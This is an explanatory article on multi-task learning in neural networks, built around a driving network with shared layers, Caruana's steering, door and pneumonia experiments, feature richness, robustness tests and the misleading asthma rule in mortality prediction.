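# Multi-task learning: when training on several tasks gives more general features, and what that means for safety

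## What multi-task training is, and what "robust" can mean

Multi-task learning is a machine learning method in which one model learns several tasks at the same time and uses some of the same internal parts for all of them. A task here means a mapping from inputs to targets with its own training signal, such as mapping a photograph of a road to the correct steering angle. Multi-task learning is usually compared with single-task learning, which trains a separate model for each task. The models are mostly neural networks, which are layered calculations with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure tunes on examples.

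Engineers built networks with several outputs before anyone argued that sharing a network between tasks was itself useful. NETtalk, a 1986 program that learned to pronounce written words, produced phonemes and stresses from one network largely because its speech synthesizer needed both. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, argued that what a network learns for one task can help it learn a related one better. A second motive for sharing is to use fewer parameters. Wang, Pourpanah and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, describe three driving tasks that take 9.68 million parameters as separate networks and 4.43 million as a single shared one.

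### One trunk, three heads

A car with a forward camera might use one network to produce three outputs from each image: a steering angle, the car's position within its lane, and the road type (one lane or two). The network's lower layers, called the trunk, turn the image $x$ into a list of numbers $h = g(x;\theta)$, called the shared representation, where $\theta$ stands for the trunk's parameters. Each of three heads $f_t$, a small calculation with its own parameters $\phi_t$, then turns $h$ into the output for one task $t$. Wang and colleagues call this layout hard parameter sharing and say it is the most common. In soft sharing, each task has its own full network, and the networks exchange information or a penalty keeps their parameters similar.

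A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes and a head can use, such as where the left edge of the road lies, how bright the tarmac is, or whether there is a guard rail. A feature can be encoded in a single entry of $h$ or spread over many.

Training needs a measure of error for each task, its loss. For steering this might be the squared difference between the predicted angle and a human driver's. Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues (2026), in *CRLoMTL*, give the standard objective, a weighted sum of the task losses. With trunk and heads written out, it is

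$$L(\theta,\phi)=\sum_{t} w_t\,L_t(\theta,\phi_t),\qquad L_t(\theta,\phi_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_t\big(f_t(g(x_i;\theta);\phi_t),\,y_i^{t}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, $y_i^t$ is the correct answer for task $t$ on image $i$, $\ell_t$ is the error on that image, and $w_t$ is a positive weight the engineer chooses. Training repeatedly computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way.

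The steering head's parameters appear in only one term of the sum, so only steering errors change them. The trunk's parameters appear in every term, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta L_t .$$

Each head sends a gradient back to $h$, and the sum of these gradients determines how the trunk changes. Caruana traces the benefits of extra tasks to this addition. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025), which uses the same layout on travel data, adds that the shared parameters "thereby encode common structure". The addition follows from calculus, but the claim that training tends to produce common structure needs evidence, because the gradients would add up in the same way if the tasks had nothing in common.

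They can also pull against each other. For a small step of size $\eta$ in the trunk, the steering loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\sum_t w_t\,\langle\nabla_\theta L_{\text{steer}},\nabla_\theta L_t\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, positive when two gradients point broadly the same way and negative when they point apart. Imagine a trunk with just two parameters, and gradients of $(2,1)$ for steering, $(1,2)$ for lane position and $(-2,1)$ for road type. Steering and road type conflict: their inner product is $-3$. With all weights equal to 1 the total is $(1,4)$, whose inner product with the steering gradient is $+6$, so the step still improves steering. Raise the weight on road type to 4 and the total becomes $(-5,7)$. The inner product is now $-3$, and the same step makes steering worse.

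Agiza and colleagues treat a negative inner product as a common indicator of conflict. The outcome people worry about is negative transfer, a loss of performance on one task caused by training on others. *Task Arithmetic in Trust Region* (2025) defines it as joint training doing worse than training on the tasks individually. For the car, this means comparing the steering error of the three-task network with that of a network trained on steering alone. A conflict at one training step is weak evidence of negative transfer, because later steps may undo the damage.

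Negative transfer depends on the training data and the size of the trunk, as well as on which tasks are paired. Wu, Zhang and Ré point out in *When Multi-Task Learning Works* that tasks with the same correct decision rule can help or hurt one another depending on where their training examples lie. If the trunk is very large, each task can use a separate part of it, and nothing transfers. If it is too small, the tasks compete for capacity and interfere with one another.

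Sharing is often expected to help with tasks beyond the original ones. A representation is versatile if many tasks, including new ones, can be learned from it with little extra data. To test this, an engineer freezes $\theta$, attaches a new head (to estimate the distance to the car ahead, for example) and trains only that head on a modest number of labelled images. Success depends partly on task diversity, the degree to which the training tasks together rely on all the features that later tasks will need.

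Fine-tuning, by contrast, is further training of an already trained network on new, usually narrower, data, and it commonly changes $\theta$ too. If the new objective contains only the new task's loss, it doesn't penalize changes to the old outputs. The steering head can then start to give different angles even though its own parameters are unchanged, because its inputs have changed.

### Encoded, used, reliable

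People who call a network's features "general" may mean that the trunk encodes them, that a head relies on them, or that the resulting outputs stay correct when conditions change. The evidence for each claim is different.

If the lane-position head is accurate over thousands of varied images, $h$ must carry information about lane position, since the head has no other access to the image. But the car may not steer by its position in the lane, because the steering head has its own weights, and its weights on the parts of $h$ that carry lane position may be close to zero. Caruana lists this freedom among the method's advantages, since hidden units that aren't useful for a task have little effect on its output if the weights to them are kept small.

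When a model has no head for a property, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from $h$ after the main training is over. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the main limitation, which is that a successful probe shows a correlation between the representation and the property but doesn't show whether the model uses the property to make its predictions.

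*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and must output their sum. Its three hidden units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but changing that unit's value would not change the output, because its weight is zero. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network adds $i$ and $j$ first and then adds $k$.

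So to show that a network uses a feature, one has to change the feature inside the network and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by removing a property from the representation and measuring the effect on the main task. In the driving network, one would remove lane position from $h$ and see whether the steering angle changes. The result is hard to interpret unless the removal is complete and leaves unrelated information intact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) argues that inspecting a probe's weights cannot replace this intervention, because the features that a probe weights most heavily need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. The strength of a feature's signal is also a poor guide to whether the network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, 2025) warns that networks may represent simple features more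 strongly than complex ones, so analysing what stands out in $h$ can give a skewed picture of the computation.

A feature can be unreliable even if the network uses it. For example, a steering head may depend entirely on painted lane markings, and an intervention may prove this, but the car will still steer badly when snow covers the paint.

Conversely, a wrong output doesn't prove that the right feature is missing. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a target that holds in the training data but can fail in use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks misled by such correlations have often learned the proper features too, but the final layer gives the spurious ones too much weight. In that case, retraining only the last layer may be enough.

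### Five tests of robustness

A claim of robustness needs to specify what must stay stable and under which changes. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness using four parts: a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (the range of changes considered) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. For example, one could claim that the car's average steering error rises by no more than half a degree as the light goes from noon to dusk, but this claim wouldn't cover midnight or fog.

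The definition covers every condition in the domain equally, so a single rare condition can make a claim of robustness false, however good the average performance is. A network can also be stable without being correct, as when it always steers straight ahead, in fog or in clear weather. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance under training conditions as necessary for robustness, but not sufficient.

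Five kinds of test matter for multi-task networks, and they change different things.

The mildest is a new task on familiar inputs. The images come from the same roads and camera, and only the target is new. Researchers often test this with a held-out task, meaning one they kept out of training. A good result supports the claim that the representation is versatile, but it isn't evidence about unfamiliar roads, because the test includes none.

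A second test keeps the task the same but changes the inputs, for example by adding fog, using a new camera, or moving to a country with different road paint. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Such shifts can change how often each answer is the right one (for example, if there are more two-lane roads than before) or what the images look like for a given answer.

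Broken correlations are a special case of distribution shift, but they deserve a separate test. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the input into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$. Given the correct answer $y$, the core features have the same distribution in training and testing, $p_{\text{train}}(x^c\mid y)=p_{\text{test}}(x^c\mid y)$, but the spurious features do not, $p_{\text{train}}(x^s\mid y)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x^s\mid y)$. Suppose nearly all the two-lane roads in the training images had guard rails and the one-lane roads had none, and the car then goes to a region where narrow mountain roads have rails. The lane markings are still just as legible, so if the road-type head now fails, it was probably relying on the rails. A failure in fog wouldn't support that conclusion, because fog blurs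 the markings along with everything else.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network err. For the steering head the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell_{\text{steer}}\big(f_{\text{steer}}(g(x+\delta;\theta);\phi_{\text{steer}}),\,y\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ limits its size. Weather doesn't search for the worst case, and an attacker does. In the physical world the change can be as crude as a sticker on a stop sign.

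If a head's classification never changes within distance $\epsilon$ of any realistic image, the head must give every realistic image the same answer. Hornischer (2026) proves this in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, assuming that a continuous path of realistic images joins any two. For example, consider a sequence of images in which a one-lane road gradually widens to two lanes, with each image within $\epsilon$ of the one before. If the head classifies the first image as one-lane, it must classify the second the same way, then the third, and so on to the last. A usable guarantee must therefore either exclude images near the borderline between classes or be probabilistic, and Hornischer finds the probabilistic version more promising.

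The last test changes the network, through further training, rather than the inputs. Engineers fine-tune the car's network on, say, motorway driving and then run all the original tests again. The earlier results may no longer hold, because fine-tuning changes the trunk's parameters.

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others, and sometimes improving on one makes another worse. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data, is a standard defence against attacks. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) agrees with earlier work that this training can make a model less robust to distribution shift, but also identifies conditions under which it does not.

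The safety problem with breadth is that people who see a model do many tasks well tend to trust it on others. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, start by observing that models with impressive accuracy under training conditions can fail in unexpected ways once people deploy them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study how people decide which questions to give a model after seeing which ones it gets right. They imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The same user may assume the second model is good at mathematics in general, give it all three kinds of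 question in equal numbers, and get a wrong answer a third of the time. The second model therefore does worse in use, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question. The driving network carries a similar risk. After seeing it read lane position and road type correctly on a clear day, a safety engineer may also trust its steering in snow, which nobody has tested.

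## Steering on simulated roads: how extra tasks change what a network learns

The driving network with three heads is a simplified version of one that Caruana built in the 1990s. He started from ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's neural network for steering a vehicle from camera images. Pomerleau had also written a simulator that generated 30-by-32-pixel images of artificial roads. Training on full images took too long to allow many repeats, so Caruana kept only one horizontal line of 32 pixels and named the result 1D-ALVINN. A single line can't show whether the road bends, but it still shows the road's edges, painted centre line and surface brightness.

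The main task was to predict the steering direction. The eight extra tasks were to report whether the road had one or two lanes, to locate its left edge, right edge, centre and centre line, and to estimate the brightness of the road, of the ground beside it and of the centre line. The simulator could compute all of these from its internal variables, so the extra labels took almost no extra work to produce.

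Caruana's shared network had 32 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and nine outputs. For comparison, Caruana trained separate networks for each task with 2, 4, 8 or 16 hidden units. Both kinds of network saw exactly the same images, and the shared network simply received nine labels per image instead of one. These are the errors on test images over ten runs (root-mean-square, so lower is better):

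| Task | Best single-task size | Shared network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | .069 | .058 | −15.9% |
| One or two lanes | .178 | .156 | −12.4% |
| Left edge | .069 | .062 | −10.1% |
| Right edge | .056 | .051 | −8.9% |
| Road centre | .037 | .034 | −8.1% |
| Road brightness | .054 | .038 | −29.6% |
| Centre-line position | .152 | .151 | −0.7% |
| Brightness beside road | .037 | .038 | +2.7% |
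| Centre-line brightness | .054 | .054 | 0.0% |

The first six improvements are statistically significant, and the last three tasks showed no improvement. If anything, the comparison favours the single-task networks, because Caruana picked the best of four sizes for them and didn't tune the size of the shared one. The exact steering figure is somewhat uncertain, though, because the single-task steering errors were .093, .069, .087 and .072 as the networks grew, and this unevenness suggests that luck in training mattered a good deal.

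A second experiment, 1D-DOORS, used real images. A robot with a colour camera wandered a hallway, and Caruana marked the doorknobs, door frames and door edges by hand. The shared network learned two main tasks, locating the doorknob and telling single doors from double ones, along with eight extra tasks. Its error was 23.5% lower than the best single-task result for the doorknob (.062 against .081) and 31.4% lower for the door type (.059 against .086). Caruana admits contriving this problem to demonstrate the method. The gains were smaller for a network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia, using data other researchers collected for other purposes.

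Hard tasks may benefit most from sharing a network. When Caruana trained a network to predict a robot's sonar and camera readings at several distances ahead, sharing cut the error by about 10% at 4 metres and 11% at 8 metres. At 1 metre, the easiest distance, the error rose by 2.7%, which could have been due to chance. Caruana advised using single-task networks for the tasks they do best, but keeping those tasks in the shared network to help it learn the others.

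Recent results are just as uneven. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) compares training on three graph prediction tasks together and separately, with the same number of updates per task (a graph is a network of linked items). Training together improved one link-prediction task from 40.4% to 43.4% and barely changed the other two. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026), training on tasks together helped a model separate foreground objects from their background, but made it much worse at locating human joints in three dimensions. The paper attributes this to the new components needed to locate joints, which were trained from scratch and disrupted layers that already worked well.

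### What the shuffle test rules out

Extra outputs could improve a network for reasons unrelated to what the extra labels mean. Gradients from unrelated tasks can act as random noise, and adding noise during training sometimes improves accuracy on new data. More outputs also send more gradient into the trunk, which acts like a higher learning rate there. If the extra tasks use up hidden units, the network has less room to memorize its training images.

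Caruana tested these explanations by shuffling the extra labels. In the steering problem, this means randomly reassigning each extra task's labels among the training images while leaving the steering labels unchanged, so an image with its left edge at pixel 5 may now carry the label 20. The network still has nine outputs, and each extra task still has the same spread of target values, but the extra labels no longer match the images. On every problem where Caruana tried this, the shared network's advantage disappeared and its performance fell to about the single-task level. Shuffling would not have removed noise or learning-rate effects, so they can't explain the gains.

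The shuffle doesn't fully rule out the explanation about hidden units, because a network can also use up hidden units fitting scrambled labels. So Caruana compared single-task networks of many sizes, and trained shared networks larger than all the single-task networks combined. The shared networks still did better.

Shuffling the extra labels breaks their link to both the image and steering. The shuffle test therefore shows that the labels must carry real information about the image, but it leaves open how closely that information must relate to steering. Answering that would require extra tasks that depend on the image but have no bearing on where to steer.

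Caruana examined task relatedness in an artificial setting by training one network on 120 functions of six variables. Each function had the form "if A is above one half, output B, otherwise output C", where A, B and C were three different variables. Caruana measured how sensitive each output was to each hidden unit. Functions with more variables in common relied more on the same hidden units, and functions with none in common tended to use different units. The network received no information about which functions were related.

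### Four ways a second task can help

Caruana, in *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, gives an earlier and fuller account of the mechanisms behind these gains.

The simplest is data amplification. Suppose that two tasks both depend on the position $F$ of the left road edge, and that the labels of each task imply a slightly wrong value for it:

$$s_1=F+e_1,\qquad s_2=F+e_2 .$$

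The average of the two signals is $F+(e_1+e_2)/2$. If the errors are independent, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the error of this average has variance $(4+4)/4=2$, and so a standard deviation of about 1.4 pixels. An engineer would need twice as many images to do as well with one task.

The gain depends on the errors being independent. If both tasks' labels contain the same mistake, averaging doesn't remove it. A noisy extra task can help if its weight is small and do harm if its weight is large. With standard deviations of 1 and 3 pixels, an equal average has variance $(1+9)/4=2.5$, which is worse than the cleaner signal's variance of 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance falls to $0.81+0.09=0.9$, slightly better than the cleaner signal alone.

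The labels in 1D-ALVINN came from the simulator and probably contained little noise, so averaging is unlikely to be the main reason for the gains there. But data amplification has a second form that needs no noise. Let $A$ and $F$ each be true or false, and consider the tasks

$$T=A\ \text{or}\ F,\qquad T'=(\text{not }A)\ \text{or}\ F .$$

When $A$ is true, $T$ is true whatever $F$ is, so its label gives no information about $F$, but the label of $T'$ equals $F$. When $A$ is false, the roles are reversed. If $A$ is true in half of 1,000 examples, a network trained on either task alone can learn about $F$ from only 500 of them, while a network trained on both can use all 1,000. Caruana confirmed the effect in experiments where $F$ was a hard function such as parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd). Theorists later used parity to prove that joint training can find shared features.

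Attribute selection is a consequence of data amplification. The left edge affects only a few of the 32 pixels, and a network with little data may have trouble telling which ones matter. A better training signal for the edge makes the relevant pixels easier to identify. Caruana detects this by checking whether connections from relevant inputs grow stronger relative to the rest when more tasks are added.

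Eavesdropping occurs when a feature is easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another. Steering may depend on the centre of the road in a complicated way, whereas the road-centre task trains the network to predict that centre directly. Once the trunk encodes the road centre for that task, the steering head can use it too.

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) reports something similar in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer with an internal width of 48 failed to learn an addition task when trained only on that task, but learned it after training on finding the maximum and the median of a list. With this earlier training, a width of 24 was enough, about a seventh of the width needed when training on addition alone. The parallel with Caruana's work isn't exact, because he trained networks on several tasks simultaneously, while these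 transformers were trained on one task after another.

During training, the error on one task may also start to rise, as if the network were memorizing its examples, and then fall again through eavesdropping, when that task's head begins to use a feature learned for another task. Caruana therefore recommends watching each task separately and saving a copy of the network whenever the task of interest is at its best. An engineer who does this trains all the tasks together but may deploy a different copy for each.

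The last mechanism, representation bias, affects which of several good solutions a network finds. Training starts from random parameters, so two runs can end with different solutions. Caruana constructed two tasks, $U$ and $V$, that share only one good solution, $S$. Each task also has one other good solution, $X$ for $U$ and $Y$ for $V$.

In one experiment, networks trained on task $U$ alone reached $S$ or $X$ equally often, and networks trained on task $V$ alone reached $S$ or $Y$ equally often. When the tasks were trained jointly, both usually ended at $S$, which would happen only about a quarter of the time if the tasks had no influence on each other.

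Caruana then changed $U$ so that networks trained on it alone always ended at $X$, and left $V$ evenly balanced between $S$ and $Y$. Under joint training, $U$ still ended at $X$, but $V$ usually ended at $Y$, although $S$ was just as good for it. The gradient from $U$ pushed the shared layer towards $X$ and away from $S$, and the gradient from $V$ didn't offset this. Caruana calls the effect a "tide". The networks had enough hidden units to solve the two tasks separately, so lack of space wasn't the cause.

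A dominant task can thus push another away from a solution they could have shared, and this can't be detected from the second task's training error. Representation bias is the only one of the four mechanisms that still matters with unlimited data, since the others compensate for a shortage of examples. Caruana conjectured that solutions serving several tasks better capture the real regularities of a domain, but had no way to test this on real tasks. The two experiments show which solutions joint training tends to reach, but they don't show that shared solutions hold up better when conditions change.

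### When the road edges disappear

Caruana tested 1D-ALVINN only on images from the simulator that produced its training images. ALVINN had trouble on real roads. *FeatureBoost* (O'Sullivan, Langford, Caruana and colleagues, 2000) reported that ALVINN's networks typically learned to detect the left and right edges of the road and little else. They steered badly when a passing truck hid an edge, or on bridges and in tunnels, where the usual edges are missing. Pomerleau had observed that new objects such as guard rails could also cause failures, and blamed the short stretch of road on which each network trained.

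O'Sullivan and colleagues argue that most learning algorithms are "lazy", extracting only as much information from the training data as they need to predict the labels. If the edges are enough to steer by on every training image, a network can minimise its training error without learning about the centre line. Human drivers do better because they can fall back on lane markings, signs or other traffic.

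A small calculation shows what a fallback is worth. Suppose five separate sets of features each predict the right answer (left or right), and each set has a 20% chance of being corrupted in use, in which case a model relying on it guesses at random. A model that uses only one set is wrong 10% of the time. Now train one model on each set and take a majority vote. At least three of the five must be wrong for the vote to fail, and if the corruptions are independent, the chance of that is

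$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+5(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.9\%.$$

In a tunnel, though, both edges disappear together. The five sets protect the car only if the same event doesn't spoil most of them.

The FeatureBoost algorithm is designed to build such a vote. It trains a model, then measures how much the model relies on each input by replacing that input with a random value from the training data and recording the increase in error. It removes some of the inputs the model relied on most, trains another model on the rest, and repeats. The final answer is a weighted vote of all the models.

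The researchers tested FeatureBoost on three problems (politicians' voting records, pneumonia risk and an artificial problem) with three kinds of learner. When they corrupted random inputs in the test data, FeatureBoost lost less accuracy than the two other voting methods they tried. The benefit was greatest for decision trees, which use few inputs, and smallest for a nearest-neighbour method that uses all of them, which fits the argument about laziness. But the algorithm handled only classification at the time, so the researchers never tried it on steering, the problem that had prompted the work.

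### Richer features without extra tasks

Adding a centre-line task pushes the trunk to encode the centre line even when steering doesn't require it. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2022) studies whether a network can learn features beyond those its task requires without being given an extra task.

Their argument starts from a definition. Let $C_P^*(\Phi)$ be the lowest loss that a linear head can reach on data from distribution $P$ using the set of features $\Phi$. A second set $\Psi$ adds nothing to $\Phi$ under $P$ if

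$$C_P^*(\Phi\cup\Psi)=C_P^*(\Phi).$$

Let $\Phi$ contain the road edges and $\Psi$ the centre line. If the edges alone are enough for perfect steering on the training roads, the equation holds and the network can drop $\Psi$ without steering any worse on them. The equation can fail for a different distribution $Q$, such as roads in tunnels, where the network may need $\Psi$ even though it was redundant during training.

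Zhang and Bottou tested this with ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network. They trained several copies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which controls things such as the starting parameters and the order of the images. They then froze the copies, joined their features into one list, and trained a new linear head on that list for each of several other image collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

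| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist (species) | CIFAR-100 (small images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One wider network | 93.9 million | 77.6 | 37.3 | 72.7 |
| Four copies, trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four copies, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten copies, trained separately | 235 million | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

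Ten separately trained copies of the network beat a single copy by less than 3 points on ImageNet, but by almost 12 on iNaturalist. The separate runs must have found different features that were nearly interchangeable on ImageNet but became useful on new tasks, because neither size nor layout explains the difference. The wider network did no better than the small one on iNaturalist, and four copies trained as one network did clearly worse than four trained separately.

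A network seems to learn many of these features during a single training run and then lose them. Zhang and Bottou joined five snapshots from different moments of one run, and the result learned from a few examples about as well as networks from five separate runs. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small, can worsen this loss of features. On CIFAR-10, another image collection, it raised a network's accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered the accuracy of a new CIFAR-100 head on the same trunk from 49.7% to 29.2%.

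Most of these experiments test new tasks, but Zhang and Bottou also tried changed inputs. They trained networks to detect tumours in images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital. Models that started from one ordinary training run averaged 66.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between repeats. Starting from the joined features of 20 runs raised the average to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. A method that reweights the data between runs, so that features already found become less useful, reached 78.2% with only two rounds. Deliberately seeking different features, as FeatureBoost does, may therefore be more efficient than relying on random seeds.

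The extra runs needn't take more computing time. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) compared one network trained for 450,000 steps with five trained for 80,000 steps each. The five short runs together scored 46.2% on iNaturalist, against 33.7% for the long run, and were slightly worse on ImageNet (77.8% against 78.4%).

Extra tasks are one of several ways to get rich features. Their advantage is that an engineer can choose the feature. If tunnels are the worry, the engineer can add a task that trains the network to find the centre line, while repeated runs may or may not produce that feature. But extra tasks need labels, which took almost no work in the simulator but required manual work for the doors.

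How the tasks are combined in training also matters. Yang and colleagues construct an example with two features and four small tasks, two of which need the first feature and two the second. They merge the tasks' data and train a single classifier on it. The best linear classifier for this mixture misclassifies the rarest type of example and gets the rest right using just one feature. If the network then keeps only that feature, no new linear head can solve the two tasks that need the other one, even though the network was trained on their data. A separate head for each task would avoid this failure, because the four losses can't all reach zero unless the trunk keeps both features.

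### Will the steering head use a spare feature?

Even if training on a centre-line task makes the shared layers represent the centre line, the steering head may not use it, because the road edges may already provide all the information it needs during training.

Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, describe a linear classifier whose features each predict the answer perfectly. Once one feature has brought the loss to nearly zero, there is almost no gradient left to increase the weights on the others. To see how strong this effect is, reduce steering to a choice between left and right, with $y=-1$ or $+1$. Let the edge feature $e$ and the centre-line feature $c$ both equal $y$ on every training image, and let the head compute the score $z=w_e e+w_c c$. With the usual logistic loss, training increases $w_c$ at a rate proportional to

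$$\frac{1}{1+e^{yz}} ,$$

where the $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant. The rate is 0.5 when both weights are zero. If the head learns the edges first and $w_e$ reaches 6, the rate falls to about 0.0025, which is 200 times slower. In a tunnel the edge feature becomes zero and the score depends entirely on the tiny weight $w_c$, so a little noise can reverse the decision. The order of learning matters here: if both features had been available at equal strength from the start, the two weights would have grown together.

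One remedy is dropout, which makes every feature unreliable during training by setting randomly chosen entries of the representation to zero at each step. Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned networks with a dropout rate of 90%, far higher than usual, and tested them on image styles absent from the fine-tuning data, such as sketches after training on photographs. Average accuracy over four datasets rose from 72.0% to 74.0%. The gain was only 0.6 points for a ResNet50 with simpler pretraining, which probably had fewer features. When they trained a network from scratch, the best dropout rate was close to zero. Heavy dropout apparently makes a head rely on more of the features the trunk already has, but doesn't help the trunk find new ones.

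Another remedy is to change the data used to train the head. Some studies of last-layer retraining, the correction for spurious correlations, reported gains even when the new data was as imbalanced as the old, which would mean that a new head finds the better features without more balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated these gains in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. In one of their four datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can use the background as a shortcut. The researchers varied the share of exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, in both the original data and the retraining data. Retraining tended to improve accuracy on the hardest group only if exceptions were more common in the retraining data than in the original data. The network already had the spare features, but a new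 head trained on similar data relied on the same features as the old one.

The problem also appears in much larger systems. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language models, in which a language model acts as the head, answering questions about an image using features from a vision network. On six tasks that require careful looking, such as matching a point in one image to the corresponding point in another, the combined models often did no better than chance. Yet the vision networks had the information, and probes could still recover it at every layer of the combined model. The language model, though highly capable, left these useful features unused. Fine-tuning it helped more than fine-tuning the vision network or the connection between them.

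For steering, this suggests combining a centre-line task with training images in which the road edges are unreliable. Pomerleau had already altered ALVINN's training images in a similar way. His method, "structured noise", added or blotted out patches of the images so that a network couldn't always rely on seeing the same part of the road.

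## Predicting pneumonia deaths: the most accurate network was not deployed

Caruana's pneumonia network was a candidate for use on real patients, unlike the steering and doorknob networks, which were research exercises. In the 1990s the United States had about 3 million cases of pneumonia a year, and hospitals admitted about 900,000 of them. Many patients recover well at home, where treatment is cheaper and more comfortable, so doctors wanted a reliable way to identify those at low risk.

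Caruana used the records of 14,199 inpatients from 78 hospitals, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. The network's inputs were 30 measurements that doctors have before admission, such as age, sex and pulse. The database also held 35 lab results, such as blood counts, but these usually arrive too late to help a doctor decide whether to admit someone, so Caruana made them extra outputs instead of inputs. The network learned to predict them during training, but a doctor using it would ignore those predictions and read only the risk score.

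The comparison network had the same inputs but only the risk output. Both networks used rankprop, a training method that puts patients in order of risk instead of predicting who will die. To score them, Caruana took the patients each network ranked as safest and counted how many had died. These are averages over ten runs:

| Share of patients judged low-risk | Deaths among them, single-task | Deaths among them, multi-task | Change | Significant? |
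|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83% | 0.74% | −10.8% | No |
| 20% | 1.44% | 1.27% | −11.8% | No |
| 30% | 2.10% | 1.97% | −6.2% | Yes |
| 40% | 2.89% | 2.69% | −6.9% | Yes |
| 50% | 3.86% | 3.64% | −5.7% | Yes |

Suppose a hospital system ranks 10,000 patients by risk and treats the safest 3,000 as low-risk. At these rates, 63 of them would die with the single-task ranking and 59 with the multi-task one. Among the safest 1,000, about 8 and 7 would die. With so few deaths, it is hard to tell a real improvement from luck.

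Caruana also tried predicting the lab results first and feeding the predictions into the risk model as inputs. This helped less than using the lab results as extra outputs.

### How accurate the networks were

The network was part of a larger project comparing machine learning methods for pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later reported that multi-task networks were the most accurate models in the study. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. On the 14,199 patients, their lead was about 0.02.

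AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are too low.

The extra tasks probably account for only part of the networks' lead. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compared 11 models, trained on 1,601 patients from a second database and tested on 686 more. The best was a multi-task network, but it also used rankprop, which the ordinary network did not. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), an earlier study of the 14,199 patients, used a single-output network and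 found that the error rates of all eight of its models were within one percentage point of each other. The clearest estimate of what the extra tasks added comes from Caruana's own comparison, in which both networks used rankprop. Where the difference was significant, the extra tasks led to about 6% fewer deaths among patients judged low-risk.

### The asthma rule

Another method in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

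Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule, which they thought was probably a true pattern. Hospitals tended to admit asthmatics immediately, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma may also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. The care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

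Caruana points out that an insurer could use the rule as it stands to forecast deaths under existing care. The rule is unsuitable for a hospital deciding whom to send home, because the hospital might withdraw the treatment that had kept asthmatics alive.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern because the rule learner had. Caruana's confidence in this varies: the wording is "certainly" in the 2015 paper, "pretty sure" in the 2017 talk, and "probably did" in the slides for another talk that year, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. The researchers could easily have tested the networks directly by changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell.

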